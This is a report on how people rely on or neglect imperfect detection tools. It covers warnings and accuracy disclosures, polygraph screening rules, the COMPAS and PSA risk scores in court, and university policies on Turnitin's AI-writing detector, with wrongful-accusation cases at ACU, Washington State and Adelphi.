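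But judges had reason to follow the algorithm. They earned 50 pence for a correct answer, and a flag was right about 63% of the time, so accusing a flagged writer was more likely to earn them the money. A wrong accusation harmed the writer, just as it harms the student in the example of the teacher who counts both mistakes equally. Von Schenk and colleagues also told judges that the algorithm outperformed people and did not give them its error rates, so the experiment can't show how a warning would have affected them.

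### When people trust the machine too little

In other experiments, people relied on a tool too little. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues showed in 2015 that people who had seen an algorithm make forecasting mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even when it had done better than a human forecaster. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight compared with their own reading of an X-ray. The radiologists also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came from the same image.

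People seem to neglect advice from language models in a similar way. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises trials in which doctors did better at some tasks with GPT-4 than without it, but did not reliably beat GPT-4 working alone. The doctors must sometimes have rejected correct advice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, also found little sign of blind copying. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, and it did little better than chance. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but it doesn't show what the doctors would have done with a seriously mistaken assessment.

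Some of the evidence for automation bias may come from people with little reason to care about the result. Of the experiments collected in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake or expertise in the task. All four that found no bias used experts working in their own field. A teacher is an expert on her students' work, but telling AI prose from human prose is a different skill, and she can rarely practise it with known answers.

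People may also resist a machine because they dislike accusing anyone. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) showed 373 participants the verdicts of a fictitious AI lie detector and its level of confidence in each. Participants departed further from the verdicts when the confidence was higher, especially when the verdict was that someone was lying. A general preference for moderate answers could explain part of this, but not why participants were more sceptical when the machine judged someone to be lying. Their changes either made the machine's judgements worse or did not improve them.

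These findings are compatible, because over-reliance and neglect both mean giving a result the wrong weight, and the same person may do both. A teacher may accept a tool's harsh grade because checking it would take an hour, then reject a high-confidence flag for misconduct because she likes the student. A general warning is a problem for developers because it encourages people to neglect weak and strong tools alike, and neglect is harmless only when the tool is weak.

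### What warnings, accuracy figures and training change

A warning can change people's opinion of a tool without changing what they do. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot about a personal conflict. The chatbot was instructed to take their side. Some people saw no label, and others saw a banner saying only that the chatbot was AI. A stronger banner warned that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the strongest added that such agreement had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

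The simple banner had no detectable effect on anything. The two stronger ones lowered trust in the chatbot slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But people who saw them were about as convinced that they had been in the right, and no more willing to repair the relationship. The experiment can't rule out a small effect on these attitudes of up to about 0.2 standard deviations.

Flattery may be a special case, because it concerns how people see themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people believe and share false content less when fact-checkers attach warnings to it. Even so, their own result resembles the one from the flight simulator, where students rated the aid below its true accuracy and followed it anyway. A developer whose survey finds users suitably sceptical of a tool can't conclude that they will act on that scepticism.

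Skitka and her colleagues tested stronger instructions on another 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. They told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the instruments and another that they had to. They told a third group that people tend to rely too heavily on such aids, and described both kinds of error. Half of all participants also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

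| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can check | 3.84 |
| You must check | 3.31 |
| You must check, and here are the errors people make | 2.59 |

Students who had the errors explained to them followed about a third fewer wrong instructions, a statistically significant difference. Neither the word "Verify" nor having a partner had a significant effect, and nothing reduced errors of omission. The effect of the explanation suggests that Parasuraman and Manzey's verdict on training is slightly too pessimistic, though students who had just heard the mistake described still made it more than 40% of the time.

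Telling people how often a tool is right seems to work better than telling them to be careful. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) asked 545 people to read transcripts of an old American game show and identify which of three contestants was telling the truth. After guessing, participants saw an AI's answer and could switch to it. The AI was right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, and half of the participants were told its accuracy.

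Participants who weren't told the AI's accuracy expected it to be about 60%, whichever of the three versions they had, and they switched about equally often with each. Those with the least accurate version ended up five percentage points less accurate than they had been on their own, a loss that disclosing the accuracy removed.

| AI's accuracy | Switched to its answer, accuracy hidden | Switched to its answer, accuracy shown |
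|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% |

Random guessing would be right a third of the time, so participants who trusted their own judgement at all had no good reason to switch to an AI that was right only a fifth of the time. Those who knew its accuracy still switched in 14% of cases. Disclosing the accuracy reduced this mistake by about a third, similar to the effect of Skitka's explanation of errors. Disclosure didn't discourage people from using the version that was right 60% of the time, which raised their accuracy by about ten points whether or not they knew how good it was. Loconte and colleagues also found that participants followed a lie detector more when its accuracy was 89% than when it was 54%.

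However, the accuracy figure in the game-show experiment was unusually good because Bhattacharya and colleagues told participants how many of the five transcripts they were judging the AI had got right. A detector's developer can only report how it did on other people's texts. Overall accuracy can also mislead when few cases are positive. If 10% of essays are AI-written, the 2023 classifier sorts 845 of 1,000 correctly when "likely" counts as a flag, so OpenAI could truthfully have called it 84% accurate. That is close to the accuracy of Loconte's better lie detector, but three in four of the classifier's flags would be wrong, and a tool that called every essay human would be 90% accurate. A teacher deciding whether to accuse a student needs to know how often a flag is right when the share of AI-written essays is similar to that in her own class.

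Confidence scores are riskier, since in Loconte's experiment they made people less likely to accept the verdicts with the highest scores. Explanations have a mixed record too. AI Consilium describes an experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and pictures explaining the recommendations did not fix this. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the machine's answer is easier than doing the task alone, but they can increase it otherwise. A teacher can't check a detector's result by looking at the sentences it highlights as "AI-like", because she has no way of knowing whether a person wrote them.

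Seeing a tool fail makes people use it less. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 577 people in which AI drew diagrams with errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases. The more errors participants saw, the less they relied on the AI. People can see errors in a diagram, but when a detector wrongly flags an honest student, the teacher often never finds out, so her own experience may leave her more confident in the detector than she should be.

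None of these trials shows that an effect lasts. Ibrahim and colleagues measured opinions right after a single chat, Bhattacharya's participants took 29 minutes on average, and Skitka's students went from training to the simulator in one session. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) raises the concern that people stop noticing a standard disclaimer after seeing it under many answers. A teacher who runs 150 essays a term through a detector would see the same warning each time, and there is little reason to expect it to keep affecting her as much as it did at first.

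A change in procedure may last longer, because it doesn't depend on the user noticing a warning. *Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before seeing it. A detector could therefore ask the teacher how likely she thinks it is that AI wrote the essay before showing her the result as a revised probability. If she entered 30%, a flag from the 2023 classifier would raise that to 55%, well short of the 90% she needs for an accusation. She would also have to admit how little she knew before she ran the test. She could still enter 80% without good grounds, and a flag would then raise that to 92%.

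## What institutions did with polygraphs and risk scores

A warning leaves each user to decide how much to trust a result, but an organisation can also forbid its staff to act on a result alone. Several US agencies have such a rule for the polygraph, and Wisconsin's courts adopted one for a risk score in 2016. Defence agencies mostly followed their rules, at least in the one year that auditors examined closely, but the US border agency turned away thousands of job applicants who failed a polygraph. Judges in Kentucky mostly ignored the recommendations that came with a risk score.

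### What a polygraph measures

A polygraph records a person's breathing, sweating and heart activity while an examiner asks questions. The examiner compares the reactions to different questions and infers whether the person is lying. The National Research Council's review *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) explains why that inference is weak. Fear of seeming deceptive changes the readings, and truthful people feel that fear too. There is also some evidence that truthful people who belong to a stigmatised group, or whom others already think guilty, react as liars are expected to.

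The council based its estimates on 57 studies of polygraph tests about specific incidents, mostly mock crimes. It concluded that these tests can distinguish lies from truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection". It thought the studies almost certainly overstated accuracy in the field, where examiners often know the evidence and nobody can independently establish who lied.

Screening employees is harder than investigating an incident because the questions are less specific. An investigator can ask "Did you take the file home yesterday?", which has a clear answer. A screener might ask "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?", and an employee who once chatted too freely at a conference might not know whether "no" is a lie. The council found no agency with clear and stable criteria for judging the answers.

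### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

To show what this means for screening, the council imagined 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed the polygraph had an accuracy index of 0.90, which is higher than the research supports. The index is the area under the curve, the measure on which OpenAI's 2023 classifier scored 0.66 in its hardest test. The examiner can set a low threshold for failing the polygraph to catch most spies, or a high one to avoid failing loyal employees. The last column of the table below is calculated from the council's figures.

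| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Chance that someone who fails is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Set to spare loyal staff | 2 | 39 | 8 | 4.9% |

With the high threshold, the test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but a test that passed everybody would manage about 99.9%.

Under the high threshold, a spy is about 51 times as likely to fail the test as an employee who is not a spy. The equivalent likelihood ratio for a flag from OpenAI's 2023 classifier is 2.9. Even so, about 19 in 20 employees who fail are not spies, because only one employee in 1,000 is a spy. The ratio would have to be about 1,000 for half of those who fail to be spies.

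The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. If agencies used it anyway, a failed test should only trigger a detailed investigation and never be the basis for a personnel decision.

### Rules against acting on a failed test

Congress had already restricted private employers through the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, which prohibits most of them from using lie detectors on staff or applicants. The Act allows some tests during investigations of a theft or similar loss, but an employer needs additional supporting evidence before dismissing someone over the result, according to the text reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller (2022). Federal, state and local government are entirely exempt, which leaves the heaviest user of the polygraph free to set its own rules.

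Those rules often resemble the council's advice. At the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, 10 CFR 709.25 bars officials from taking adverse personnel action solely because of a failed or unclear test, and from using the test in place of another required investigation. In 2006–2007 the department also cut its screening programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Since 2017, the guidelines for all security clearances have likewise barred officials from acting against someone solely because of an examiner's reading of the charts (ClearanceJobs, 2017).

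The best evidence on whether an agency obeyed its rule is the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence's *Department of Defense Polygraph Program Process and Compliance Study* (2011). Contractors visited the department's nine polygraph programmes and the eleven offices that decided on clearances. The programmes had carried out 43,434 examinations in a year, nearly 95% of them for security screening. The contractors interviewed officials and sampled files, and found nobody whom the department had punished for failing or refusing a test unless the person had admitted something to the examiner. They heard of one earlier case, in which the Secretary of Defense reversed the punishment on appeal.

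The finding is fairly convincing, though the department paid the contractors who reported it, and they called its programme "extremely impressive". They checked only a sample of files. The department's databases also did not record how many people failed without admitting anything, and the rule exists to protect those people.

The department also did little of the follow-up that the council had recommended. The rule prevented officials from acting on a weak result but did not make them look for better evidence. In the intelligence agencies' files, employees with unresolved tests typically kept their access under conditional clearances. Months passed between polygraphs, and in most cases the contractors saw little further investigation beyond interviews. During those months, loyal employees remained under suspicion and any spies could go on reading secrets.

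The protection also has a gap. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5210.91* (2010), people who refuse the test or can't complete it successfully "may be denied access" to certain classified information. The job-board article *Failing a Polygraph and Keeping Your Job* points out that this can happen without any admission. For an analyst whose job is to read that information, losing access might amount to losing the job.

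### Job applicants at the border agency

Applicants have less protection than employees. ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Directive 2* (2020), the government-wide policy on polygraphs for security clearances, does not cover tests of whether an applicant is suitable for a job. A 2010 law against corruption requires US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) to give such a test to everyone it hires for law enforcement, with exceptions for some veterans.

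U.S. Customs and Border Protection gave polygraph tests to about 33,000 applicants between fiscal years 2013 and 2016. *Most Complaints about CBP's Polygraph Program Are Ambiguous or Unfounded* (2018), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, reports that 28% passed, 41% failed, 5% had inconclusive results, and 26% admitted something that disqualified them. Those who failed could try again after two years.

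| | Defense Department, 2010–11 | CBP applicants, 2013–16 |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 43,434, mostly screening | about 33,000 |
| Share passed | about 94% of screening tests | 28% |
| What usually followed a failure without an admission | more tests, often with access kept | rejection, with a retest after two years |

About 13,500 people were in CBP's "fail" category, but we don't know how many of them had told the truth. If all 33,000 applicants had been honest, only about 5,300 would have failed at the low threshold in the council's example. So either many applicants lied or CBP's test failed honest people much more often than the example assumes.

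CBP's commissioner blamed applicants for the agency's polygraph failure rate, telling the Associated Press that the agency was not attracting the people it wanted (Los Angeles Times, 2017). He put the rate at about 65%, which apparently included disqualifying admissions, while eight other law enforcement agencies averaged 28%, according to The Durango Herald. The inspector general warned against such comparisons because agencies recruit different people and screen them out at different stages.

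CBP later changed the test's format and relaxed its restrictions on past marijuana use. Pass rates generally improved after changes like these, according to GAO's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2024), and FEDmanager's *CBP Still Not Meeting Hiring Goals Despite Changes* reports a rise from 25% to 40%. The improvement suggests that an applicant's chances depended a good deal on when she applied. It does not prove that the old test had been failing honest people, since applicants who no longer had to hide marijuana use had less to lie about.

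The failure rate also hurt CBP, which had about 2,000 unfilled jobs in early 2017. An applicant who thought the result was wrong could do little. CBP had no formal procedure for complaints. The inspector general reviewed 157 complaints and found that 130 were too vague to check, 21 were untrue and six were true. CBP had dealt adequately with only one of the six. Even a good procedure would mostly have caught rude or careless examiners rather than wrong results, because an applicant can rarely prove that she never took drugs.

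### Polygraphs in the leak hunts of 2025 and 2026

Since early 2025 the government has also used polygraphs to find out who talks to journalists. That February, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ordered that every polygraph in her department include a question about unauthorised contact with the media and nonprofit organisations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Noem Directs Polygraph Use to Target Homeland Security Leaks* (2025). By the end of April the FBI had confirmed that it was giving employees polygraphs to trace leaks (Michigan Public, 2025).

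Polygraph tests were already permitted for questions about leaks of classified information, and their use then spread to leaks of unclassified information. *Trump Administration Using Polygraphs to Investigate Unclassified Leaks* quotes government workers who told Reuters that managers in three departments had ordered tests after unclassified information appeared in the press. It also quotes Homeland Security staff who said managers had threatened to dismiss them if they refused. Dismissing someone for refusing a test does not break a rule against acting on its result, but the threat makes the employee's consent hardly voluntary. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that a draft Pentagon plan from that year, not yet approved, would add random polygraph tests.

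Loving (2026) reported in *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* that investigators polygraphed about 50 members of the Pentagon's Joint Staff in August 2026 over leaks about the war with Iran, including a munitions shortage. CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* described tests of several dozen senior officials that summer and cited two sources who said nobody had failed the questions about leaking.

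Investigators can learn little from that outcome. Suppose all 50 people were innocent and the tests performed as in the council's example. With the low threshold, about eight people would be expected to fail, and the chance of all 50 passing would be about one in 6,000. With the high threshold, that chance would be 82%. Fifty passes therefore suggest that the test rarely fails anyone, and in the council's example such a test misses eight out of ten guilty people.

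### Deterrence and admissions

Defenders of the polygraph can reasonably argue that the test works even if its charts are unreliable, because people who expect to face it behave better, stay away from sensitive jobs, or confess. The National Research Council itself thought the test probably has some value of this kind.

Polygraph examinations do produce real admissions. Some CBP applicants admitted to domestic violence, molestation, or being an accessory to murder, which an agency that gives people guns and authority would want to know. CBP spent $72.3 million on its programme over the four years, or about $8,400 for each disqualifying admission. In the Defense Department's study, about 12% of examinations in most programmes led to an admission. The rate was 20.7% at the National Security Agency, which was allowed to ask about crime and drugs as well as spying.

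But only 85 of the 1,555 admissions the NSA recorded over five months concerned counterintelligence, the subject that usually justifies the test. The other 1,470 concerned suitability issues, such as undetected crimes. CBP's applicants made some of the gravest admissions in the interview before the polygraph test began. A skilled interviewer might have obtained some of these admissions without a polygraph.

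An agency could estimate how many admissions are due to the polygraph by randomly assigning applicants to a polygraph or to an equally long interview without one, then comparing the admissions. The council had no such trial, so it relied on field reports and indirect evidence. Deterrence is even harder to measure, because nobody can count the spies whom the polygraph discouraged from applying.

The defence also conflicts with the case for releasing a weak tool with its error rates stated, and this difficulty matters more for developers of AI tools. The council noted that the deterrent depends on what people believe about the test, not on its accuracy. An agency would frighten its staff less if it told them that 1,598 of the 1,606 people who failed were loyal. A school might deter some cheating with a bad detector that students believed in, but it would have to keep quiet about how bad the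 detector was, and honest students would be afraid of it too.

### COMPAS and two meanings of "fair"

Risk scores have a clearer test of accuracy than polygraphs, because police either arrest a released defendant again or they don't. COMPAS, one of the best-known risk scoring tools, is sold by Northpointe (now Equivant). It uses a defendant's criminal record and answers to a questionnaire to score him from 1 to 10 on scales that include the risk of a new offence. Northpointe groups the scores as low, medium and high. The questionnaire has no question about race, and Northpointe has not published how it weighs the answers.

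In May 2016 Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. COMPAS had overestimated risk more often for Black defendants and underestimated it more often for white defendants. Among defendants who were not charged with a new crime, it had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants medium or high risk. Among those who were charged again, it had rated 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants low risk.

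Northpointe replied that the scores were equally predictive for both groups. About 63% of Black defendants with medium or high scores went on to face a new charge, compared with about 59% of white defendants with those scores. Northpointe's claim was correct, as was ProPublica's claim about the error rates.

| Broward County, medium or high score counted as a flag | Black defendants | White defendants |
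|---|---|---|
| Base rate of a new charge within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Chance that a flag was right | 63% | 59% |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 1.6 | 2.2 |

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that these facts are linked. If p is the base rate, PPV the chance that a flag is right and TPR the share of reoffenders whom the score flags, then

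false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

Suppose a score's flags are right 60% of the time for both Black and white defendants, and it catches 60% of reoffenders in each group. With Broward County's base rates of reoffending, its false positive rate would still be 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white ones. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan independently proved a similar result, that no score can be equally reliable for both groups and also have equal error rates unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

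A county could equalise the false positive rates by setting a higher cut-off for Black defendants, but a "high" score would then mean something different depending on the defendant's race, and a court would probably not allow separate cut-offs. Which sense of fairness matters more depends partly on whose position one takes. A judge wants to know how often a score is right, while a defendant who would never reoffend cares about his chance of being wrongly flagged. The base rates measure new charges, so if the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the score will count some of the difference in arrests as a difference in behaviour.

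Both likelihood ratios are lower than the 2.9 of OpenAI's withdrawn classifier. COMPAS looks more useful mainly because so many defendants face new charges that a flag is often right even if it adds little information. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in 2018 that people recruited online, who read a short description of each defendant, predicted about as accurately as COMPAS did.

### The warnings in State v. Loomis

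Eric Loomis was charged in Wisconsin over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, and the risk-scoring tool COMPAS rated him high risk. The judge mentioned the score when he sentenced Loomis to prison. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not challenge the score because COMPAS's developer kept its workings secret, and that statistics about groups should not decide an individual's sentence.

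In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed courts to go on using COMPAS, with conditions. A score may not determine whether a defendant goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must give other reasons for the sentence. Any report that contains a score must also carry written warnings:

- The company does not disclose how it calculates the score.
- The score describes groups and cannot identify a particular person who will reoffend.
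- Some studies suggest that it may rate minority offenders as higher risk disproportionately often.
- Nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population.
- Its makers designed it for decisions about treatment and supervision, and not for sentencing.

Loomis lost anyway. The sentencing judge had said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the court accepted this.

A rule that judges may not rely on a risk score alone is hard to enforce. Defense Department contractors could check for sole reliance on polygraphs by searching files for people who had failed a test, admitted nothing and lost their jobs. A judge always has other material in the file, such as the offence and the defendant's record, and can cite it sincerely even if the score influenced the decision. The Harvard Law Review argued in 2017 that warnings about the scores were unlikely to make judges sceptical,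 since they do not tell a judge how much to discount a score.

No published study appears to have compared Wisconsin sentences before and after the warnings, so their effect is unknown. Experiments on other warnings give little reason for optimism. In Skitka's flight simulator, a reminder to verify made no significant difference. Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan tested the effect of risk information itself by asking 340 judges to sentence an imaginary defendant. The same risk score made judges less likely to send a relatively affluent defendant to prison and more likely to send a poor one. A warning about how a tool was built does not address this difference in how judges respond to a score.

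### Kentucky and Dane County

The Arnold Foundation developed the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) to help judges decide whether to release people before trial. It uses nine factors, all drawn from the defendant's age, current charge and record. The foundation published the points for each factor, so the PSA avoids the secrecy Loomis complained about.

On the scale that predicts a new arrest, a defendant under 23 gets two points for his age and three for having another case pending. If he has no other record, those five points put him at level 4 out of 6. If a court had dismissed the other case, his lawyer can show that the total should be two points, which is level 2, but nobody could have recalculated Loomis's score this way.

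Kentucky made risk scores a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011 and switched from an older score to the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in 2013. The 2011 law told judges to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money unless they had a reason not to. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac wrote that about 90% of defendants would have gone free immediately on those terms if judges had followed the recommendations, but only 29% did. Stevenson studied more than a million criminal cases in the state and found that the law produced a small rise in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also rose slightly.

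Kentucky's judges therefore did not defer to the score, but their departures from it did not necessarily help defendants. Alex Albright found that judges overrode the recommendation for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants with the same moderate risk.

A randomised trial by Kosuke Imai and colleagues in Dane County, Wisconsin, measured the PSA's influence more directly. The judge saw the PSA report in about half of 1,891 cases, chosen by case number. In the other half, the researchers calculated the recommendation but did not show it to the judge. The judge's decision matched the recommendation 70% of the time when it was hidden and 76% when it was visible. Most of the agreement would therefore have happened without the report, and the share of defendants who had to post cash bail was about a quarter in both groups.

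When the judge and the PSA disagreed, the judge was usually more lenient, the opposite of the pattern in Kentucky. In a later analysis of the same trial, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the PSA did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and that following it mechanically would have made them worse, mainly by imposing unnecessary bail. The trial covered one county and essentially one decision-maker, so other judges might respond differently. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied judges elsewhere and found that 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

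These results count against the claim that institutions will treat any official-looking number as the truth. Whether people defer to a result seems to depend on whether they already have a way of deciding. Judges are used to making this decision without help, they answer for it personally, and many had strong habits before risk scores were introduced. A border agency official reviewing a failed polygraph doesn't have a judge's confidence that she could make the right call unaided.

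The Pretrial Justice Institute, a nonprofit that had long promoted risk scores as an alternative to money bail, reversed its position in February 2020. It said the tools could no longer be part of its solution, because they rely on data from an unequal system of policing and courts and so cannot remove that system's racial disparities. Neither publishing the points nor making the tools more accurate would answer this objection. The Kentucky evidence supports the objection only in part. After allowing for differences between regions, Stevenson found that risk scores did not reduce racial disparities in detention, but did not clearly widen them either. The institute's reversal did not remove the tools from courts, which could keep using them without its approval.

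### What carries over to AI tools

People guard against the kind of error that hurts them. Judges may read in the newspaper that someone they released attacked a person, but they never find out which of the people they jailed would have behaved well. This may be why Kentucky's judges so often rejected lenient recommendations. The Defense Department has its own reason to obey a rule against dismissing people for failed polygraph tests, because the rule also protects it from losing trained staff. A university has less reason of its own to avoid punishing a student, so a developer cannot assume that it will hold back.

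The accused person's ability to contest a result varies even more. To contest a PSA score, a defence lawyer needs a list of points and a correct criminal record. COMPAS's weights are secret, but the defendant can check the record and answers that went into the score. After a failed polygraph, there is almost nothing to check. A flag from a style-based AI detector is closer to the polygraph, because the student can't recalculate the score or show which sentence caused the mistake. Publishing the detector's code would not help her much, because she could know every weight in the neural network and still not know which fact about her essay is wrong.

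A flag from an AI-text detector is easier to check with a second test than a failed polygraph is. A teacher who doubts a flag can look at the student's drafts or talk with the student about the essay. The National Research Council observed that doctors can follow an imperfect screening test with a more accurate one, but that no such test exists to follow the polygraph. Repeating the polygraph is a poor substitute, since someone who failed because of nerves may well fail again. Even if the errors were independent, retesting all 1,606 people who failed in the council's example would still flag about 256 loyal employees and six spies. Computer analysis of the same charts is not a second test either. *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the Pentagon was preparing AI for its polygraph work. Critics replied that scanning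 speech or faces for lies would compound the errors.

The safeguards that made the Defense Department's rule work do not carry over to a public website. The department trains its examiners, audits its programmes, and has officials who can overturn a decision. Under ODNI's directive, every federal programme that uses polygraphs for security clearances must pass an outside quality audit every two years. A developer could require similar audits of institutions it approves, but not of a teacher who pastes an essay into a free detector.

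## What universities did with AI-writing detectors

Turnitin added an AI-writing detector to its plagiarism software in April 2023 and advised customers not to punish a student based on its result alone. Many universities gave their staff the same instruction, which was much like the federal rules for polygraphs, but some teachers and officials still accused students based on a score. Universities then began to switch the detectors off, and several did so in 2025 and 2026, when the best detectors were becoming accurate.

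### A detector that arrived overnight

Turnitin turned the detector on for its customers on 4 April 2023. It gave them less than 24 hours' notice, no way to disable the detector and no explanation of how it worked, according to Vanderbilt University's *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023). Campus Technology's *Turnitin AI Detection Rates* (2023) reported that, by July, almost 98% of institutions using Turnitin had the detector enabled. Few of them can have carefully considered whether to adopt it in that time.

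The University of Kansas' *Why you should use caution with AI detectors* praises Turnitin's launch guidance, which told teachers to take the detector's predictions with a big grain of salt. Turnitin also explained that it would rather miss some AI text than falsely accuse someone, and it put the false positive rate at 1%. Six weeks later, its chief product officer conceded that "real-world use is yielding different results" from the company's laboratory tests, according to Campus Technology's *Turnitin* (2023). Instructors and administrators worried most about false positives.

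Many teachers used AI detectors despite the warnings. Eighteen months after the launch, *AI Detectors Falsely Accuse Students of Cheating* (Davalos and Yin, 2024) reported that about two-thirds of teachers said they used them regularly.

### The rule at Australian Catholic University

Two weeks after Turnitin's AI-writing detector appeared, Australian Catholic University (ACU) told staff in *Turnitin AI writing detection tool* (2023) that false positives were relatively rare but that a flag should not be the only evidence behind an allegation. This sensible advice applied to the decision to refer a student for misconduct as well as to the final verdict.

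*University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) reported that internal documents recorded nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them over AI. Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called these figures "substantially overstated" and would not say how many students the university had wrongly accused. She said it dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and immediately dismissed any case where Turnitin's detector was the sole evidence. Under the 2023 advice, staff should never have referred students on the detector's evidence alone.

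Emails and documents that the broadcaster ABC obtained indicate that the university regularly relied on the detector's report alone. A paramedic student whose essay the detector scored at 84% asked for further evidence and received a copy of the same essay without the highlighting. Integrity officers also asked students for their notes and internet search histories. Broadley said this practice had ended. One nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her, during which her transcript read "results withheld". She believes this was part of the reason she did not get a graduate job.

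A dismissed case doesn't prove that the student wrote the essay, and the students who spoke to the ABC were those with a grievance. But staff still opened cases based on a detector score, despite Turnitin's warning and the university's own advice. Australian Catholic University (ACU) turned the detector off on 17 March 2025, at first as a pilot, according to its *Turnitin AI indicator tool* (2025). Bergin reports that ACU had by then known of problems with the detector for more than a year.

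### Washington State's hearing boards

Washington State University also barred staff from bringing a misconduct case on a detector's result alone, and its hearing boards enforced the rule. The university cancelled its contract for Turnitin's detector in February 2026. In a memo explaining the decision to instructors, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, its vice provost wrote that 33% of the boards' cases about AI use between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible", because the detector's result was the only evidence (Davis, 2026).

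In a third of the cases, an instructor had broken the rule and the board had caught it. That is better than a wrongful punishment, but the student had already gone through an accusation and a hearing. Davis described "growing distress and anger" among students over such cases. The memo does not give the number of cases, so the 33% could mean a dozen students or several hundred. Some of them may have used AI, since the boards found only that the evidence was insufficient.

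The memo's best-known figure, about 1,485 wrong flags, is an estimate. Davis multiplied the 148,547 pieces of work that Turnitin's detector checked at the university in autumn 2024 by a 1% false positive rate. That rate applies only to human-written work, so if 10% of the papers were AI-written, the figure would be about 1,340. The memo does not include the number of correct flags, or the number of wrong ones that led to an accusation.

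Another reason Davis gave, unrelated to error rates, was that instructors could see Turnitin's result but students could not, so students had no chance to raise a problem before their instructors did.

### How far the retreat went

Vanderbilt was one of the first universities to disable Turnitin's detector, in August 2023. It calculated that a 1% false-positive rate could have meant about 750 papers wrongly flagged out of the 75,000 it submitted in 2022. It also complained that Turnitin would not explain which patterns the detector looked for. Baylor let the feature expire that December because of uncertainty about its accuracy, according to Baylor University's *Turnitin AI Expiration*. The University of Waterloo in Canada stopped using it in September 2025, citing unreliability and bias against students whose first language is not English (University of Waterloo, *Discontinuing use of AI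 detection functionality in Turnitin*, 2025).

By 2026, inaccuracy was no longer the only objection to detectors. In August, an MIT committee (2026) accepted that some detectors are reasonably accurate on purely AI-generated text, but it still advised instructors not to rely on them. It expected students to respond to each better detector with a better "humanizer", and it thought that policing AI use made students and instructors distrust each other. A lower error rate would address the problem Vanderbilt had calculated but would do much less to reduce this distrust. MIT's disciplinary committee does not consider a detector's output sufficient evidence by itself.

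In October, AFP's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026) described the move away from detectors as a national trend, but it is not universal. According to its *Turnitin AI Writing Detection Pilot*, Fresno State in California enabled Turnitin's detector in summer 2025 for a year-long trial. The University of Melbourne also still uses the detector and insists that a flag is not definitive proof. One student there told the students' union, UMSU, that someone at the misconduct hearing had admitted knowing how unreliable the technology was. The university dropped the allegation a week later.

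Cancelling a licence also doesn't stop an instructor from pasting an essay into a free online detector. Washington State says it does not endorse any AI detector and warns that sending students' work to outside services may break privacy law, but it does not ban detectors.

### Newby v. Adelphi

Adelphi University in New York lost in court after relying partly on a detector. A professor ran Orion Newby's essay through Turnitin and got an AI score of 100%, according to Steptoe's *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*. Newby denied using AI and submitted results from two other detectors that had rated the essay human-written. In December 2024, Adelphi's academic integrity officer found him responsible and sent him to a plagiarism workshop. The same officer then rejected his appeal, according to LCW's *Court rules that university must expunge record for student*.

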